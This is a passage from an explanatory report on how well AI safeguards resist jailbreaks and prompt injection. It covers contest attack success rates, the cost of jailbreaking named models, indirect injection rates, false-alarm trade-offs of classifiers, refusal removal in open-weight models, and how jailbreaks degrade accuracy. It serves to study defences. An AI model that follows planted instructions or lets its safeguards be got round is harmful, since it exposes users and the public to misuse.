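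A more capable model is not necessarily more robust to attack. Using data from a public contest, AISI compared models' scores on a science test with how often attacks on them succeeded. The scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes most of the differences to how much work a company had put into its defences. This suggests that refusals may not become robust just because models improve, but that developers can make them more robust by working on defences.

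Results from 2026 show that safeguards have improved, but unevenly. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for them below an estimated $14,000. That figure is a lower limit for the attacks FAR.AI tried, so a better-funded or more inventive attacker might still succeed.

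Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds against the newest models. The company runs public contests to find attacks and uses the results in its tests.

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are low for a single attempt, but the chance of at least one success grows with repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would give a 77% chance of at least one success against GPT-6.2 Astra on biological weapons. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one version of an attack will often resist the next. A company can also ban a user who keeps trying. But attacks collected in earlier contests are not adapted to a new model, so the rates may understate how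 often a determined attacker could succeed.

Contest results need similar care because success rates depend heavily on who takes part and what they try. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, the share of successful attempts ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, 9.3% of submissions hijacked Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence and 23.8% did so with PromptGuard. PromptGuard is unlikely to have made the agent easier to hijack, so the two groups of submissions probably differed in other ways.

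Prompt injection has followed a similar course. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's own finding that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in material the model reads. This gap matters more when an agent handles a lot of hostile material. If each planted instruction had an independent 2.87% chance of success, an agent that met 100 of them would have a 95% chance of following at least one. At the failure rate for direct injections, the chance would be 1%. The direct and indirect tests differ in difficulty, so the figures do not isolate the effect of where the text comes from. They do show that a model can resist one kind of attack almost perfectly and still be more vulnerable to a closely related one.

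### The price of false alarms

A system that refused everything would be immune to jailbreaks, so a low attack success rate means little unless we also know how many harmless requests the system blocks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of Anthropic's classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations. The latest version flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial, which Anthropic ran in the background without showing users the effect.

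Even a rate this low can mean that most blocked requests are harmless. Suppose 10 out of a million requests are real attempts to get help with a weapon, and the classifier catches them all. At a rate of 0.05%, it blocks 500 requests, of which 490 are false alarms. A company may accept that many false alarms to prevent a catastrophe, but they would be hard to justify just to stop a chatbot from swearing.

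How much a defence interferes with legitimate use depends on how distinct the forbidden requests are from harmless ones. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed instructions to make a nerve agent, whereas programmers constantly ask about software flaws. AISI suggests that types of misuse with few harmless counterparts may be easier to defend against for this reason. Planted instructions such as the friendly email are even harder to defend against. With PIGuard, the agent's task completion rate fell from 74% to 39%, and the search still succeeded in 71% of scenarios.

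Anthropic's classifiers block a narrow range of content that hardly any honest user needs, which limits how far their success could carry over to other attack goals. A classifier would need the operator's rules to distinguish a proper refund from an improper one, and the facts to distinguish a true statement from a false one.

### Models that anyone can download

Most of these safeguards disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights. As AISI points out, whoever runs the model can switch off the monitoring and easily remove the trained refusals, and the developer cannot fix weaknesses in copies people have already downloaded. Anyone running the model can also use prefills. Hosted models can be strongly protected, but not all are. AISI's experts broke an open-weight system much faster than a well-defended hosted one, but about as fast as the weaker hosted systems.

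The security gap between open and closed models matters more as open models improve. *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the security company F5, reports that open models are catching up with closed ones in capability while the security gap stays much the same. AISI expects any given level of capability to become cheaper to reproduce over time. It thinks strong safeguards on the leading systems can still delay when a dangerous ability becomes widely available, which gives governments and others time to prepare.

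Developers of open models could filter certain harmful material out of the training data, a safeguard that doesn't rely on refusals. AISI cites early evidence that this can keep a model from learning a dangerous skill, with little effect on harmless ones. If jailbreaks work because refusal training changes a model only slightly and leaves it able to answer, filtering would address the cause, because even a jailbroken model could give little help. It is not yet clear how precisely developers can filter, and filtering would not help against injections, which use abilities the model needs for its ordinary work.

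### What a jailbreak yields

A jailbreak that gets past a safeguard may also make the model's answers worse. Researchers can measure this loss by applying the jailbreak to harmless exam questions, which have known answers and which the model has no reason to refuse. Cunningham and colleagues did this with two attacks of a type that had worked against the first version of their classifiers. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the second attack therefore removed most of the model's advantage over guessing.

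Cunningham and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier studies, but they do not treat the loss as reliable protection. They take the difference between the two attacks as a sign that other attacks could preserve more of the model's ability. AISI's results support that concern, because the universal jailbreaks it found extracted forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards.

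The two findings are compatible. AISI's experts kept working until they had a jailbreak that preserved accuracy, and AISI's estimates of effort include that work, whereas Anthropic's researchers measured two particular attacks. Preserving accuracy therefore adds to the effort an attacker needs. A safeguard that blocks the simple methods and leaves only those that garble the answer has reduced the harm, even though its attack success rate is above zero.

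The usual measures of jailbreak success don't fully capture how useful an answer is. Under Anthropic's rule, a jailbroken answer that met 10 grading criteria would count as a success if an unprotected model's answer met 20. Half of a general explanation may still be useful, but a laboratory procedure with half its steps missing may not work. AISI adds that a model's willingness to comply does not show whether its information is correct or whether a novice could use it.

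Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed that companies grade each jailbreak by the capability it unlocks, its scope and how easy it is to use, much as security teams grade software flaws. A method that works on every question but ruins the answers could then rank below a narrower one that leaves the model's knowledge intact.

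When an attack makes a model less accurate, that loss offers the least protection where the attacker doesn't need the model's expertise. Instructions for a weapon are useful only if many details are right, but leaking a password, issuing a refund or writing a short email takes little skill. An agent that had lost half its scientific knowledge might still be able to send the email.
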